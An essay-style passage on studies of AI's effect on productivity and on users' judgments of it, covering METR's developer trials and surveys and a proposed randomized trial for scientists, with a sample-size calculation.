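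One reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, argues that the trial is compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups in other groups. If results vary as much between trials of AI as they do between trials in medicine and economics, a second trial of the same tools could well have had a very different result. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI slowed down most developers in early 2025. It doesn't show that the 16 developers in this trial were right that AI had saved them time. They reported a 20% saving, but the 95% confidence interval for their slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

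The result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by 18% among the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% among the others, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers who expected a lot from AI refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

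By November 2026, METR was comparing one model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants randomly received either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the other group reached in eight. The same month, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarised METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

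Better models don't necessarily make people better at judging how much the models help. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students and 71 researchers. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of these questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

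Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. The survey involved different people and asked about value instead of speed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. If so, reading about other people's mistakes changed how they interpreted their own experience, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of using AI from the effects of reading about it.

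### How far the findings apply to scientists

Noy and Zhang's participants wrote fairly generic business documents, and most submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. A mathematician who gives a reasoning model an unsolved problem is testing a far more capable system on something that may matter much more to them. Like those participants, Ken Ono became worried about his work after a model surprised him. His shock may have lasted longer because it was more personal, but he is one person and he chose to tell his story.

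The direction of the effect also depends on the task. ChatGPT was very good at writing press releases, and people became more excited after using it. But in the laboratory trial, novice biologists who had AI came to think it was helping them less. A scientist's opinion of a model is likewise more likely to rise after trying it on a problem that suits it, so two colleagues who test the same model on different problems could end up further apart in their opinions.

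METR's developers resemble scientists more closely than the professionals do, because they were experts working on their own projects. Their mistake is a reason to doubt scientists' estimates of the time they save, such as the average of nearly seven hours a week in the 2026 survey by Google and its partners. It gives much less reason to doubt that a model solved a problem, because scientists can check the result. Donald Knuth could prove that Claude's rule worked, and Scott Aaronson could check the function that GPT-5 suggested. But Aaronson also said that he and his co-author would have found the function themselves within a week or two, and the developers were bad at estimating how long work would have taken without AI.

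The developers misjudged something they could have timed, and loss-of-control risk is much harder to judge from use. Their error is a reason to give little weight to how confident scientists are about that risk, though the error doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A trial designed for scientists could answer more of these questions, but it would need a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d, measured in standard deviations, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

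n = 16/d²

Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the rise in optimism in Noy and Zhang's experiment, would take 400 people per group. If everyone also answered the same questions beforehand, and their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the requirement would fall to about 400 × (1 − 0.8²), or 144 per group.

It would also be hard to find enough scientists willing to go without AI, as METR found with developers. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing two models, as METR also did. They could randomly give mathematicians an older or a newer model for several months, and ask them before and after about AI's abilities, their own careers, misuse and loss of control. If those with the newer model came to worry more about their careers but no more about loss of control, that would match what most scientists said publicly in 2025.
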